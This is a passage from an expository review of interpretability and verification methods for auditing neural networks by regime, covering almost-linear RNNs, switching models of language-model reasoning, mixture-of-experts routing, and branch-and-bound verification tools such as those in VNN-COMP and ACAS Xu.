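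Ordinary training often fails to find a minimal model. Tamura and Tanaka compared direct training of small networks with a method that starts with ten ReLU units and makes some of them permanently linear. This merges regions, but the method never merges two regions that each contain a fixed point. It then retrains the smaller network. The table shows how often each approach produced a minimal model of four three-variable chaotic systems.

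| System | Fixed points | Direct training | Reduction and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chua, 3 scrolls | 5 | 23% | 82% |
| Chua, 4 scrolls | 7 | 3% | 49% |
| Chua, 5 scrolls | 9 | 3% | 8% |
| Dadras | 5 | 0% | 15% |

For the Dadras system, the retrained networks placed only 22% of the fixed points correctly. In direct training, adding ReLU units generally reduced the error but increased the number of regions visited. The number of regions in a trained network is therefore a poor guide to how many the task requires.

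*Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs* (Brenner and Koppe, 2025) found the same gap in networks that perform tasks. When the task was to repeat eight symbols after a delay of 200 steps, a network with a single ReLU unit often did so perfectly. One such network read and repeated the symbols in one region and stored them in the other during the delay. Fully nonlinear networks did worse and spread their solutions over hundreds of regions.

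Harder tasks needed more ReLU units. Brenner and Koppe trained a pair of networks to translate commands such as "run opposite left after walk right" into actions, with one network reading the command and the other producing the actions. Accuracy was highest, at over 99.9%, with 32 ReLU units in each network, which allows about four billion regions per network. Accuracy could also exceed 99% with only four ReLU units in the second network, whose regions separated commands containing "and" from those containing "after". But this required the first network to be fully nonlinear, so the readable regimes depended on a network with up to $2^{128}$ regions.

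Among networks that each had to learn eleven tasks, those with few ReLU units did best when examples were scarce, because the tasks shared regions. With 500 examples per task, fully nonlinear networks were the most accurate and used largely separate regions for each task.

It is unclear how far the small counts extend to systems with more variables. *The Dynamic-Probabilistic Consistency Gap in Chaotic Surrogate Modeling* (2026) models the Lorenz-96 system with 20 observed variables using 50 ReLU units, which allow about $10^{15}$ regions. The number of units was a design choice, and fewer might have been enough.

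### Switching models of language-model reasoning

Language models that reason step by step also produce a sequence of internal states. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (Carson and Reisizadeh, 2025) recorded the last layer's activations after each sentence in about 9,800 chains of reasoning from eight models. It kept the 40 directions in which the activations varied most, which account for about half of the variance.

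To choose $K$, Carson and Reisizadeh first fitted one linear rule that predicts each state from the previous one. It explained 51% of the variance, and its errors formed several clusters. They then fitted mixtures of normal distributions to the errors, and BIC and a similar criterion suggested four components. BIC tends to overestimate the number of components when the errors within each are not exactly normal, and they acknowledge that the real structure is more complex than four regimes. Some clusters could also reflect differences between the eight models.

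The resulting switching system explained 68% of the variance on new chains. In a separate comparison, it explained 74%, while a single linear rule in the same 40 directions explained 58%. Four regimes that each predicted only a constant shift explained 35%, so the linear rules matter at least as much as the regime labels.

These figures may be too high. Carson and Reisizadeh define each regime's probability using only the sentences so far, but they compute it with the forward-backward algorithm, which normally also uses later sentences. If it did so here, they chose the regime using information about the state they were trying to predict.

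The regimes also transferred poorly between models. A system fitted to Llama-2-70B on mathematics problems explained 73% of the variance on those problems and 65% on a different kind of question, but only 48% when Mistral-7B solved the same problems.

Carson and Reisizadeh interpret the four regimes as phases such as breaking down a problem, putting together an answer or getting stuck in a loop, but they don't report checking these names against the text. A separate experiment gives better evidence that regimes can be meaningful. They inserted misleading prompts into chains of about 50 sentences and repeatedly measured how likely the model was to call a false claim true. A system with three regimes (rejecting the claim, undecided and accepting it) predicted the model's final position with 88% accuracy for Llama-2-70B and 85% for Gemma-7B. The best accuracy among simpler methods was between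 65% and 78%, as the paper's text and table give different figures. These three regimes correspond to something measured separately from the fit, but the experiment was designed to move the models from one position to another, so finding distinct regimes is less surprising.

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, tested the idea further on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, before and after training for reasoning. They again used BIC to choose $K$, and the models effectively used between 2.6 and 5.8 regimes on average. Shuffling the regime labels made the predictions much worse, but this is a weak test, because shuffling the segments of a piecewise-linear approximation to a parabola would also ruin the fit, and a parabola has no natural regimes. Shuffling the sentences was more informative, because it removed the advantage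 over a single linear rule, so the regimes depend on the order of the reasoning.

Harrasse and colleagues also used the fitted system to change what models do. Transferring a reasoning model's dynamics to its base model improved the base model's results on difficult problems. Using the system to discard unpromising partial answers beat a majority vote over sampled answers in 11 of 12 settings, by up to 12.5 percentage points. The fitted dynamics therefore contain useful information about whether reasoning will succeed, although a smooth model without separate regimes might contain it too.

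### Regimes by design and regimes by fitting

The regimes describe an almost-linear network exactly, because the network applies those linear rules. The switching models of language models are only summaries. With four regimes, they leave about a quarter of the variance unexplained at each sentence, and the 40 directions had already left out half of the total variance. The recorded activations are also only part of a language model's memory, because the model can use all the earlier text when it generates the next sentence.

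The best results also come from systems with very few variables. A chaotic path through three variables visits only a small part of the space, and a few linear rules can cover it. An ordinary network with hundreds of ReLU units isn't limited to a few linear regions, and Brenner and Koppe's results suggest that it will often use many even when the task needs only two.

An auditor who finds hundreds of regions in a recurrent network can't conclude that the task is complicated, and a two-region network that performs the same task doesn't explain the one under audit. If the auditor can influence the design, it may be better to ask for a network with few ReLU units and check how much accuracy it loses. For a finished network, a fitted switching system has to predict new sequences over many steps, with each regime label chosen using only earlier steps in the sequence.

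## Regimes in language models

Most of the methods described so far assume that a network applies one linear function in each of its regions, but most language models don't work this way. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Most are transformers, which keep a vector of numbers for each token and update it in a series of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately.

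### Why constant slopes no longer define a regime

Attention computes a weighted sum of vectors from the tokens so far. The vectors and the weights both depend on the input, so attention multiplies one function of the input by another, and the result isn't linear even when we fix which units are on or off. Normalisation steps such as LayerNorm also divide each vector by a measure of its own size, and the feed-forward layers of most current models use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. The slopes therefore change continuously with the input, and there are no regions of constant slope to count or merge.

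A regime can instead be a set of inputs that the model answers by the same mechanism, meaning the same intermediate steps in the same parts of the network. For example, a model might add some triples of numbers by starting with the first two and others by starting with the last two. The local model is then a short algorithm instead of a linear function. The requirements for the number of regimes, their coverage and a readable membership rule stay the same.

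### Exact linear maps for single inputs

It is still possible to write a language model's output as a linear function of one particular input. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, does this by treating some of the numbers inside the model as constants. Take the activation function Swish, which multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{Swish}(x) = x \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

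At $x = 2$, Swish's multiplier is 0.881 and its output is 1.762. Freezing the multiplier gives the linear function $0.881x$, which matches Swish at 2. At $x = 1$, the linear function gives 0.881, while Swish gives 0.731. The slopes differ even at 2, where the linear function's slope is 0.881 and Swish's is 1.091.

Golden freezes the attention weights and the divisors in the normalisation steps in the same way. If $x_i$ is the vector for the $i$th token of a prompt, the model's output vector is then

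$$y = \sum_i J_i \, x_i,$$

with one matrix $J_i$ per token. For models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, this sum matched the real output with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$, or $10^{-3}$ at lower numerical precision. The matrices also have a simple structure, because a few directions account for most of their effect. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", some of these directions correspond to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden".

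It is easy to find a matrix that matches a function exactly at one input. For any function $f$ and any non-zero input $x$, the matrix $f(x)\,x^\top / \|x\|^2$ turns $x$ into $f(x)$. Golden's matrices are more informative because they come from the model's own weights and activations, but they don't divide the inputs into regimes. Each prompt needs its own set of matrices, so $K$ is as large as the number of prompts. Golden notes that the matrices would be extremely different even a short distance from the input. Each matrix is also far too large to read, with over nine million entries in Llama 3.2 3B.

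An auditor could try to cluster the matrices, as Sattelberg and colleagues clustered Jacobians, but one of Golden's pilot experiments suggests that choosing the right matrix for a new prompt may already require knowing the answer. Golden took the linear map that an intermediate layer of Qwen 3 8B applies to "The Golden Gate", applied it to the prompt "Here is a painting of the", and mixed the result into the model's activations. The model continued with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco", so the frozen map apparently contains much of the first prompt's answer.

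### Swapping parts of a computation

Researchers can test for a mechanism more directly by changing a model's internal state. In an interchange intervention, they run the model on two inputs and copy part of its state from the second run into the first. If they know what that part stores, they can predict how the output will change.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied this test to GPT-2 small after training it to add three numbers $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ from 1 to 10 without error. Suppose the first input is (4, 2, 8), which sums to 14, and the second is (3, 9, 5), which sums to 17. If the part copied from the second run into the first stores $X + Y$, the swap replaces 6 with 12, and the model should answer $12 + 8 = 20$. Each hypothesis about what the part stores leads to a different prediction.

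| What the copied part stores | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| $X$ | 13 |
| $Y$ | 21 |
| $Z$ | 11 |
| $X + Y$ | 20 |
| $Y + Z$ | 18 |
| $X + Z$ | 10 |
| $X + Y + Z$ | 17 |

The first three candidates describe a state in which the model hasn't added anything yet, the next three describe partial sums, and the last describes the finished sum. A candidate's faithfulness is the share of swaps in which the model gives the predicted answer. Individual units are unlikely to store these values, so Pîslar and colleagues trained a search procedure to find the best 256 directions to copy within the model's state, which consists of 4,608 numbers at each layer.

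In the twelve-layer model, the search could locate $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ separately up to layer 4, so the model had not yet added them. At layer 11 it could locate only the finished sum. Between those layers, all the informative candidates were only partly faithful. The candidates $X + Y$ and $Z$ fitted better than the others, probably because attention only reaches earlier tokens, so the model has access to $X$ but not $Z$ when it processes $Y$. The finished sum was perfectly faithful at every layer, but this means little, because copying everything that affects the answer always produces the second input's answer.

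### Different mechanisms for different inputs

A candidate that predicts 70% of the swaps could be mostly right or completely misleading. Pîslar and colleagues considered the possibility that it is right for some inputs and wrong for others. They tested each candidate on every pair of inputs, in both directions. An algorithm then searched for the largest group of inputs within which one candidate reached a chosen level of faithfulness. It assigned the group to that candidate and repeated the search on the remaining inputs. It assigned any leftover inputs to the finished-sum candidate, which explains nothing about the mechanism. Coverage is the share of inputs assigned to an informative candidate.

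Lowering the required faithfulness raises coverage. At layer 7 of the adding model, when the required faithfulness was 90% or higher, combinations of candidates covered more of the 1,000 possible inputs than single candidates did. At 80%, combining candidates made no difference to coverage.

A second task, with 64 possible inputs, was to evaluate logical formulas such as "not (not true and false)". A model can evaluate the bracket first and then apply the outer "not", or move the outer "not" inside the bracket, which turns "and" into "or". The table shows the coverage at layer 10.

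| Required faithfulness | One candidate | Two candidates combined |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 50% or less | 75% or 88%, depending on the pair |
| 80% | 100% | 100% |

In the pair with 88% coverage, for some inputs the layer stores only whether a "not" precedes the first value. For others, it stores that value after applying both the inner and outer "not".

These regimes are defined by mechanism, and there are only two. However, a second candidate gives the algorithm more ways to cover inputs, so some gain is expected. The algorithm groups inputs by checking which swaps succeed, so it produces a list of inputs for each candidate but no rule for assigning new inputs. Pîslar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a hypothetical readable rule, in which the order of addition depends on the size of $X$. An auditor of a general-purpose model would need a rule that covers new inputs, although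 a list is enough for 64 formulas.

The test can also be too easy to pass. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined the step that translates a network's state into the variables of a candidate algorithm. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm can be made to fit any network that solves the task perfectly, given the right translation. They also trained flexible translations on language models that had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The fit reached 100% even for models with random weights, which can't do the task, so the answers came from the translation, just as they came from the membership rules that contained them.

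Pîslar and colleagues allowed only linear translations, which are much more restricted. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments on such sentences, linear translations came close to a perfect fit only once training was complete. High faithfulness is therefore better evidence when the translation is linear, but this assumes that networks store information linearly.

### A bag of heuristics

A large language model that learned arithmetic from ordinary text seems to work quite differently. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =", mostly in Llama3-8B, which answers 95% of them correctly. A few attention heads (separate units of an attention layer) copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt. Feed-forward layers in the second half of the model then produce the answer. These components account for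 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score it gives the correct answer.

Each neuron in a feed-forward layer has an activation, which depends on the prompt, and a fixed output vector, which raises the scores of some tokens. The activation of a heuristic neuron follows a simple numerical pattern. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the result has a 6 in the tens place, when an operand leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5, or when both operands are equal. Some neurons that respond to a single operand seem to prepare information for later layers and don't promote answers directly.

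For each of the four operators, Nikankin and colleagues selected the 200 most influential neurons in each of 16 layers, or 3,200 per operator. These are about 1.5% of the neurons in those layers, but they were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour. An automatic procedure matched 91% of them to at least one heuristic. A match required only about a 60% overlap between the prompts that fit the heuristic and the prompts that activated the neuron most, and many of the matches therefore have exceptions.

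Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the heuristics matter by switching off all the neurons of one heuristic type at a time. On prompts where that heuristic applied, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other prompts. The model still answered most prompts correctly because several heuristics support each answer. In a second experiment, they switched off neurons from several of the heuristics that applied to a given prompt. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while removing randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it far less.

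### Why overlapping heuristics are not regimes

Only one regime's local model applies to each input, whereas each prompt activates several heuristics that together produce the answer. This difference greatly affects the length of the description. Suppose that a model has ten heuristics for the result's range (0–29, 30–59 and so on up to 299), ten for its last digit, and three for its remainder after division by 3. For $226 - 68$, the active heuristics are "between 150 and 179", "ends in 8" and "remainder 2". The numbers 158, 168 and 178 satisfy the first two, but only 158 satisfies all three.

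Combinations of the same 23 heuristics identify every whole number from 0 to 299, because each range contains exactly one number with a given last digit and remainder. An auditor who treated each combination of active heuristics as a regime would have to list 300 regimes, one for each answer. The list for the real model would be much longer, because it has thousands of heuristic neurons per operator, with overlapping patterns and activations of different strengths. This illustrates Olah's objection to tabulating a network's behaviour.

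A model can answer incorrectly even if each of its heuristics works when checked separately. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more associated neurons on average, so the errors didn't come from a shortage of heuristics. But the neurons' total contribution to the correct answer was slightly lower on those prompts. An auditor looking for such errors has to test the heuristics' combined effect.

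Coarser divisions may still be useful. Any two operators share about half of their important neurons, so addition and multiplication use partly separate mechanisms. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, a 2026 follow-up, reports that earlier work found a similar separation between arithmetic and other abilities, and that removing the arithmetic neurons severely damages arithmetic but leaves many other abilities comparatively intact. "Arithmetic" might therefore be a reasonable regime for an auditor, even though its internal workings don't divide into smaller ones.

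The heuristics may also be more organised than they appear. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) proposes that language models add numbers digit by digit, with separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. A neuron that responds to results with a remainder of 4 after division by 5 could then belong to the units circuit, since those results end in 4 or 9. A neuron for results between 200 and 290 could belong to a circuit for higher digits. If so, three circuits, one for each digit, would replace a long list of heuristics. However, the supporting analysis is small and exploratory, and the circuits would still work together on every prompt rather than one at a time.

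### Routing in mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts language models have a built-in partition. Many smaller networks, called experts, replace each ordinary feed-forward layer, and only a few of them process any given token. According to *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026), this has become the dominant design for frontier language models. Its main purpose is to save computation, because a model can have many parameters without using them all for every token.

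A small component called the router chooses the experts. If $x$ is a token's vector and $r_i$ is a list of weights for expert $i$, the router computes

$$g_i(x) = \frac{e^{\,r_i \cdot x}}{\sum_j e^{\,r_j \cdot x}}$$

and selects the $k$ experts with the highest values. The layer's output is the sum of $g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$ over the selected experts, where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. The router is therefore an exact membership rule of the same form as the explanatory gate of Cheng and colleagues, and an auditor with access to the model can record every choice. But the gate uses input features that a person can understand, whereas the router uses the model's internal vector.

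There are also far too many possible routes. The open model gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers and selects 4 of 32 experts in each, according to the configuration in Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*. That allows 35,960 selections per layer, and

$$\binom{32}{4}^{24} = 35{,}960^{24} \approx 2 \times 10^{109}$$

routes through the whole model for a single token. OLMoE, a smaller model that selects 8 of 64 experts in each of 16 layers, has about $2 \times 10^{154}$. Real text uses only a tiny fraction of these routes, but training usually includes a penalty that spreads tokens evenly over the experts, which works against a small number of common routes. Even a fixed route doesn't determine a linear function, because the experts and the attention layers are themselves non-linear.

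The partition would be more useful if each expert had a recognisable function. An auditor could then describe 32 experts per layer instead of $10^{109}$ routes.

### What experts respond to

Most of the evidence suggests that experts don't specialise in topics such as medicine or law. Lasy and colleagues quote the developers of Mixtral, an early open mixture-of-experts model, who saw no obvious patterns in how the router assigned experts by topic. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that rank among the most used in more than 80% of the subject areas compared.

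*A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) found that a bilingual model used a narrower set of experts for test items on grammar than for items on syntax. This suggests that routing depends partly on linguistic category. The result doesn't show that each category has its own experts.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that experts perform narrow tasks. They collected the passages on which each expert's output was largest and asked a language model to describe the expert's role in one sentence. One expert in OLMoE completes chemical suffixes such as "-amine", another closes brackets in LaTeX, and an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B deals with the administrative geography of Iran. A second language model then used each description to distinguish ten passages that activated the expert from ten that didn't.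 Most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8. Scores tended to be higher in models that use a smaller share of their experts for each token.

Herbst and colleagues also wrote new test sentences for 30 of the OLMoE experts, based only on their descriptions. The router consistently selected the expected expert at the relevant word, whereas by chance it would have done so about one time in eight. The descriptions therefore predict some of the router's choices on new sentences.

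But they may leave out most of what an expert does. Lasy and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a large set of features with only a few active at a time. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it, and sorted them into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with a single topic would have all 20 features in one group. On average, the features fell into 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 for random features, so an expert's features are a little more coherent than a random collection. One expert responded both to C and C++ preprocessor directives and to spices and herbs.

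Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training might produce such mixtures. Subjects that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. The penalty for using experts unevenly may also force the router to spread the tokens of one text over many experts, so the tokens of a text about cooking can't all go to a cooking expert.

They then generated longer descriptions that list an expert's roles and tested them on harder data, where the expert was active in only 15% of the passages. The average F1 score was 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE, compared with 0.38 and 0.31 on the same test for descriptions made with Herbst and colleagues' method. Scores in the original study were much higher, partly because its test sets were balanced. If the expert is active in a share $p$ of the passages, always answering "active" gives an F1 score of $2p/(1+p)$, which is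 0.67 when $p$ is one half and 0.26 when $p$ is 15%.

The two studies agree that experts don't correspond to broad topics, but they differ on whether an expert has one narrow job or many. The answer may depend on which tokens one looks at. Herbst and colleagues started from the passages where an expert contributes most, so their descriptions could capture its strongest role accurately but miss weaker ones. Lasy and colleagues' test is more relevant to an auditor, who has to account for everything the router sends to an expert. Even their descriptions are unreliable, though, since for gpt-oss-20b the expert was active in fewer than half of the passages that matched its description.

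Routing can still help an auditor locate a particular behaviour. Lasy and colleagues cite one study in which a model kept most of its ability to write code after half of its experts were removed, and another in which safety refusals were switched on and off through a small set of experts. These results show that certain experts matter for a behaviour, but the same experts may also do many other things.

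### Paths through several layers

The sequence of experts across layers may be easier to interpret than any one expert. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* followed 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, recording the top expert in each layer. The paths differed visibly between colons in Python type annotations, colons that introduce a phrase and colons in times of day. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) also found paths that mainly handle punctuation, people's names or verbs such as "said" and "explained", although the models were not explicitly trained to specialise this way.

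These findings are encouraging, but paths divide the tokens much more finely than experts do, and the small networks trained on shuffled labels showed that a fine partition can separate classes that the network never learned. A better test would group the paths into a few bundles without looking at the text, then measure how much of the model's routing can be predicted from a description of each bundle. The three uses of the colon were also chosen in advance, so they don't show how many bundles a whole model would need.

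*Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* concentrates tokens in fewer paths by making neighbouring layers share a router. A token's vector changes only a little from one layer to the next, so these layers tend to select the same expert for it.

### Training models to have readable experts

Other designs try to make the individual experts interpretable. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, use experts so small that each can only write along a single direction. The router compares each token with a reference vector for every expert, so a researcher can read an expert's speciality from its vector. Early layers sorted tokens mainly by how common the word was, and deeper layers sorted them by syntactic class. Changing individual experts altered the model's output in the expected way, which is better evidence of what an expert does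 than a label alone. These changes also worked with ordinary routers, so the special router mainly makes the experts easier to read.

*Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) similarly found that specialisation came from the training recipe and that the type of router made little difference. The experts in its model, which had 559 million parameters and 256 experts, formed stable linguistic categories, but so did those of a model with a standard router and the same recipe.

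Using many more experts also seems to help, since each one then handles fewer tasks. Lasy and colleagues point out that this requires more experts than is efficient for a given amount of computation, and more than typical open models have. The list of experts would also be very long, and because the model would still combine several for each token, an auditor would face the same difficulty as with the arithmetic heuristics.

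## Auditing a network regime by regime

Suppose an auditor has a list of a network's regimes, each with a local model and a membership rule. If the local models are short enough, the auditor can read them for mistakes, such as a loan score that falls as income rises. The auditor can also test the network separately in each regime, provided the membership rule can be used to find inputs from that regime. For some networks, the auditor can replace the tests with a computer-generated proof that covers every input in the regime.

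### Proving a property inside one region

Within one activation region, the network computes a single linear function $a \cdot x + c$. To check that the output never exceeds a limit $t$ there, a computer solves

$$\max_x \; a \cdot x + c \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_i\,(w_i \cdot x + b_i) \ge 0 \;\text{ for every hidden unit } i.$$

Here $w_i \cdot x + b_i$ is unit $i$'s weighted sum in terms of the network's inputs, and $s_i$ is 1 if the unit is on and −1 if it is off. Further inequalities can restrict the inputs to a realistic range. This maximization is a linear program. If the maximum is at most $t$, the property holds for every input in the region. Otherwise the solution is a counterexample. The same method can check that one output always exceeds another, because the difference between two linear functions is linear.

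Xu, Vaughan and colleagues extended the check to whole sets of inputs in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) by stepping from region to region, as AffineLens does. In one example, they tested whether a network with 20 hidden units was monotonic in one of its two inputs. The area they chose overlapped five regions, and the slope had the wrong sign in one of them, so they could identify exactly where monotonicity failed.

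They also looked for small changes to MNIST images that would make a network with 60 hidden units predict a different digit. Changing each pixel by at most 1% of its range was enough for 11 of 50 test images. When they allowed changes of 5%, they sometimes visited more than 10,000 regions before finding a change that worked.

### Splitting only where necessary

Most current verification tools avoid listing regions. They first calculate a range for each unit's weighted sum over all the inputs in question. A unit whose range is entirely positive is always on, and one whose range is entirely negative is always off. The rest are undecided. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the usual way to handle them. If the weighted sum $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the unit's output $h$ satisfies

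$$\alpha z \;\le\; h \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. These straight-line bounds lead to a bound on the network's output. If that bound is too weak to prove the property, the tool picks an undecided unit and considers the "on" and "off" cases separately. This procedure is called branch and bound. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains, a tool can also split the set of inputs. It proves the property once it has proved every branch, and refutes it once any branch yields a counterexample.

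The XOR network shows how this saves work. Its output is $f = 2u - 4v - 1$, where $u = \max(0, s + 1)$, $v = \max(0, s)$ and $s = x + y$. Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Then $s$ lies between −2 and 2, and both units are undecided. The bounds $u \le \frac34(s + 2)$ and $v \ge \frac38 s$ give only $f \le 2$, so we split on $v$:

- If $v$ is on, $s$ is at least 0, so $u$ must be on too. The output is $1 - 2s$, which is at most 1.
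- If $v$ is off, $s$ is at most 0 and $u$ is still undecided. The new bound $u \le \frac12(s + 2)$ gives $f \le s + 1$, which is at most 1.

The second branch contains two linear regions, which the proof does not need to separate. In a large network, one branch can cover an enormous number of regions. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) notes that splitting on a well-chosen unit makes far more progress than splitting on a poor one. In the worst case, the number of branches still grows exponentially with the number of undecided units.

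### What verification tools can handle

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 tools on a wide range of problems. The table shows some results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines branch and bound with fast calculations on graphics processors. A tool settles a case by proving the property or finding a counterexample.

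| Network | Inputs | Parameters | Inputs covered by each check | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | All states within set limits | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | Ranges of positions and speeds | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to one image | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 150,528 | 138 million | Small changes to one image | 18 of 18 |
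| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | Small changes to one image | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove something about a network. Proofs are possible even for a network as large as VGG16, partly because small changes to one image leave most units fixed as either active or inactive. But each proof covers only one image and its close neighbours, not a regime such as "photographs of dogs". The proofs that cover a network's whole working range come from systems with a handful of inputs.

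One of the competition's problems is very close to proving that a regime exists. Its network steers an aircraft along a taxiway and has four inputs, including the aircraft's position and heading. The problem's designers had approximated the network with a set of linear models, each for its own region of inputs and with its own error margin. For each model, the tools had to prove that

$$Ax + b + e_{\text{low}} \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; Ax + b + e_{\text{high}}$$

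for every input $x$ in the region. Nine tools settled all 60 cases, proving 59 and refuting one.

A proof like this establishes the tolerance for every input, not just for a sample. If the local model never exceeds 0.85 in its region and the proven tolerance is 0.01, the network never exceeds 0.86 there. An auditor can therefore check limits on the output by reading the local model. The auditor can't check slopes this way, because a tiny ripple in the network's output can reverse the slope while staying within the tolerance.

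The audit also depends on the tool being correct. In the main part of the competition, the organisers counted one incorrect answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases but gave ten incorrect answers on other problems. The transformer problem is unlikely to expose false proofs, because its designers had removed most cases with counterexamples. An auditor could reduce the risk of error by comparing the results of independent tools.

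Problems that are hard in the worst case are not always hard in practice. Four tools settled all 100 cases in which a network encoded a logical formula with up to 100 variables, much like the networks in Stargalla and colleagues' hardness proof. But these formulas were random, and a supplier who wanted to hide something could choose a harder one.

The tools still mostly cannot check language models. The competition's sentence-classification problem uses a language model to turn each sentence into numbers, but the tools check only a small classifier with 30 inputs and 128 hidden units. They proved the property in 418 cases and found counterexamples in 662. The proofs cover sets of numbers, which may not include every harmless rewording of a sentence.

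### A collision-avoidance system divided into 45 parts

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It originally relied on tables that took up more than two gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), a proposed replacement uses 45 neural networks that need about three megabytes.

The designers divided the inputs in advance according to the previous advice (five options) and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude (nine values), as *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes. This rule is short and assigns every input to one part. But each part has its own network with 300 hidden units, so an auditor can't understand these networks by reading them and has to check them by computer.

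Progress on this problem has been fast. In 2018, *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* reported safety proofs for 177 sets of inputs, though 52 of the proofs ruled out only particular wrong advice. Xu and colleagues later checked three safety properties on all 45 networks by visiting linear regions. For two of the properties, visiting one region was enough to expose each violating network. For the third, exposing most of the violating networks took visits to up to about 10,000 regions.

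The 2026 competition used ten properties, which specify how the networks should behave over given ranges of positions and speeds. Early attempts to check them took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 combinations of property and network within a limit of about two minutes each. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. The division into 45 parts helped to organise the checks, and branch and bound dealt with the regions inside each network without needing a short list of linear regimes.

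However, checking every part separately doesn't prove that the whole system is safe. Each piece of advice changes the aircraft's path and helps determine which network gives the next one, so a series of turns that each satisfy the rules could still end in a collision. According to the 2020 work, there was no proof that collisions were impossible. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) later analysed the networks together with the aircraft's motion and concluded that they were unsafe. An auditor of a system that acts repeatedly therefore has to check sequences of regimes as well as single ones.

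### How many tests each regime needs

When a proof is impossible, the auditor can test random inputs from each regime. If the network fails on a share $p$ of a regime's inputs, the chance that $n$ independent tests all pass is $(1 - p)^n$. This chance drops to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If an auditor finds no failures in $n$ tests, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. A bound of 0.1% requires 3,000 tests. To get this bound for every regime, the auditor needs 30,000 tests for ten regimes and 30 million for ten thousand.

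These test counts are too low if the auditor wants to be 95% confident about all the regimes at once. Suppose ten regimes each have a failure rate of 0.1%. Each has a 5% chance of passing its 3,000 tests, so the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The standard correction divides the permitted 5% risk by the number of regimes.

| Regimes | Total tests without correction | Total tests with correction |
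|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 30,000 | 53,000 |
| 10,000 | 30 million | 122 million |

An auditor who only needs to bound the overall failure rate at 0.1% can ignore the regimes and run 3,000 tests on random inputs. The extra tests needed to audit each regime separately protect people whose inputs fall into small regimes. For example, if a network always fails in a regime that contains 0.05% of the inputs, 3,000 random tests have a 22% chance of missing the problem.

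Rarer regimes are harder to find. If a regime contains one input in a million, 100,000 random tests miss it about 90% of the time. An auditor needs three million random tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the auditor knows the membership rule and can use it to pick inputs from the regime, 3,000 tests give the same bound as for any other regime. Being able to target rare regimes in this way is the greatest advantage of regimes for testing, but the auditor has to know that the rare regime exists.

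### When dividing the tests helps

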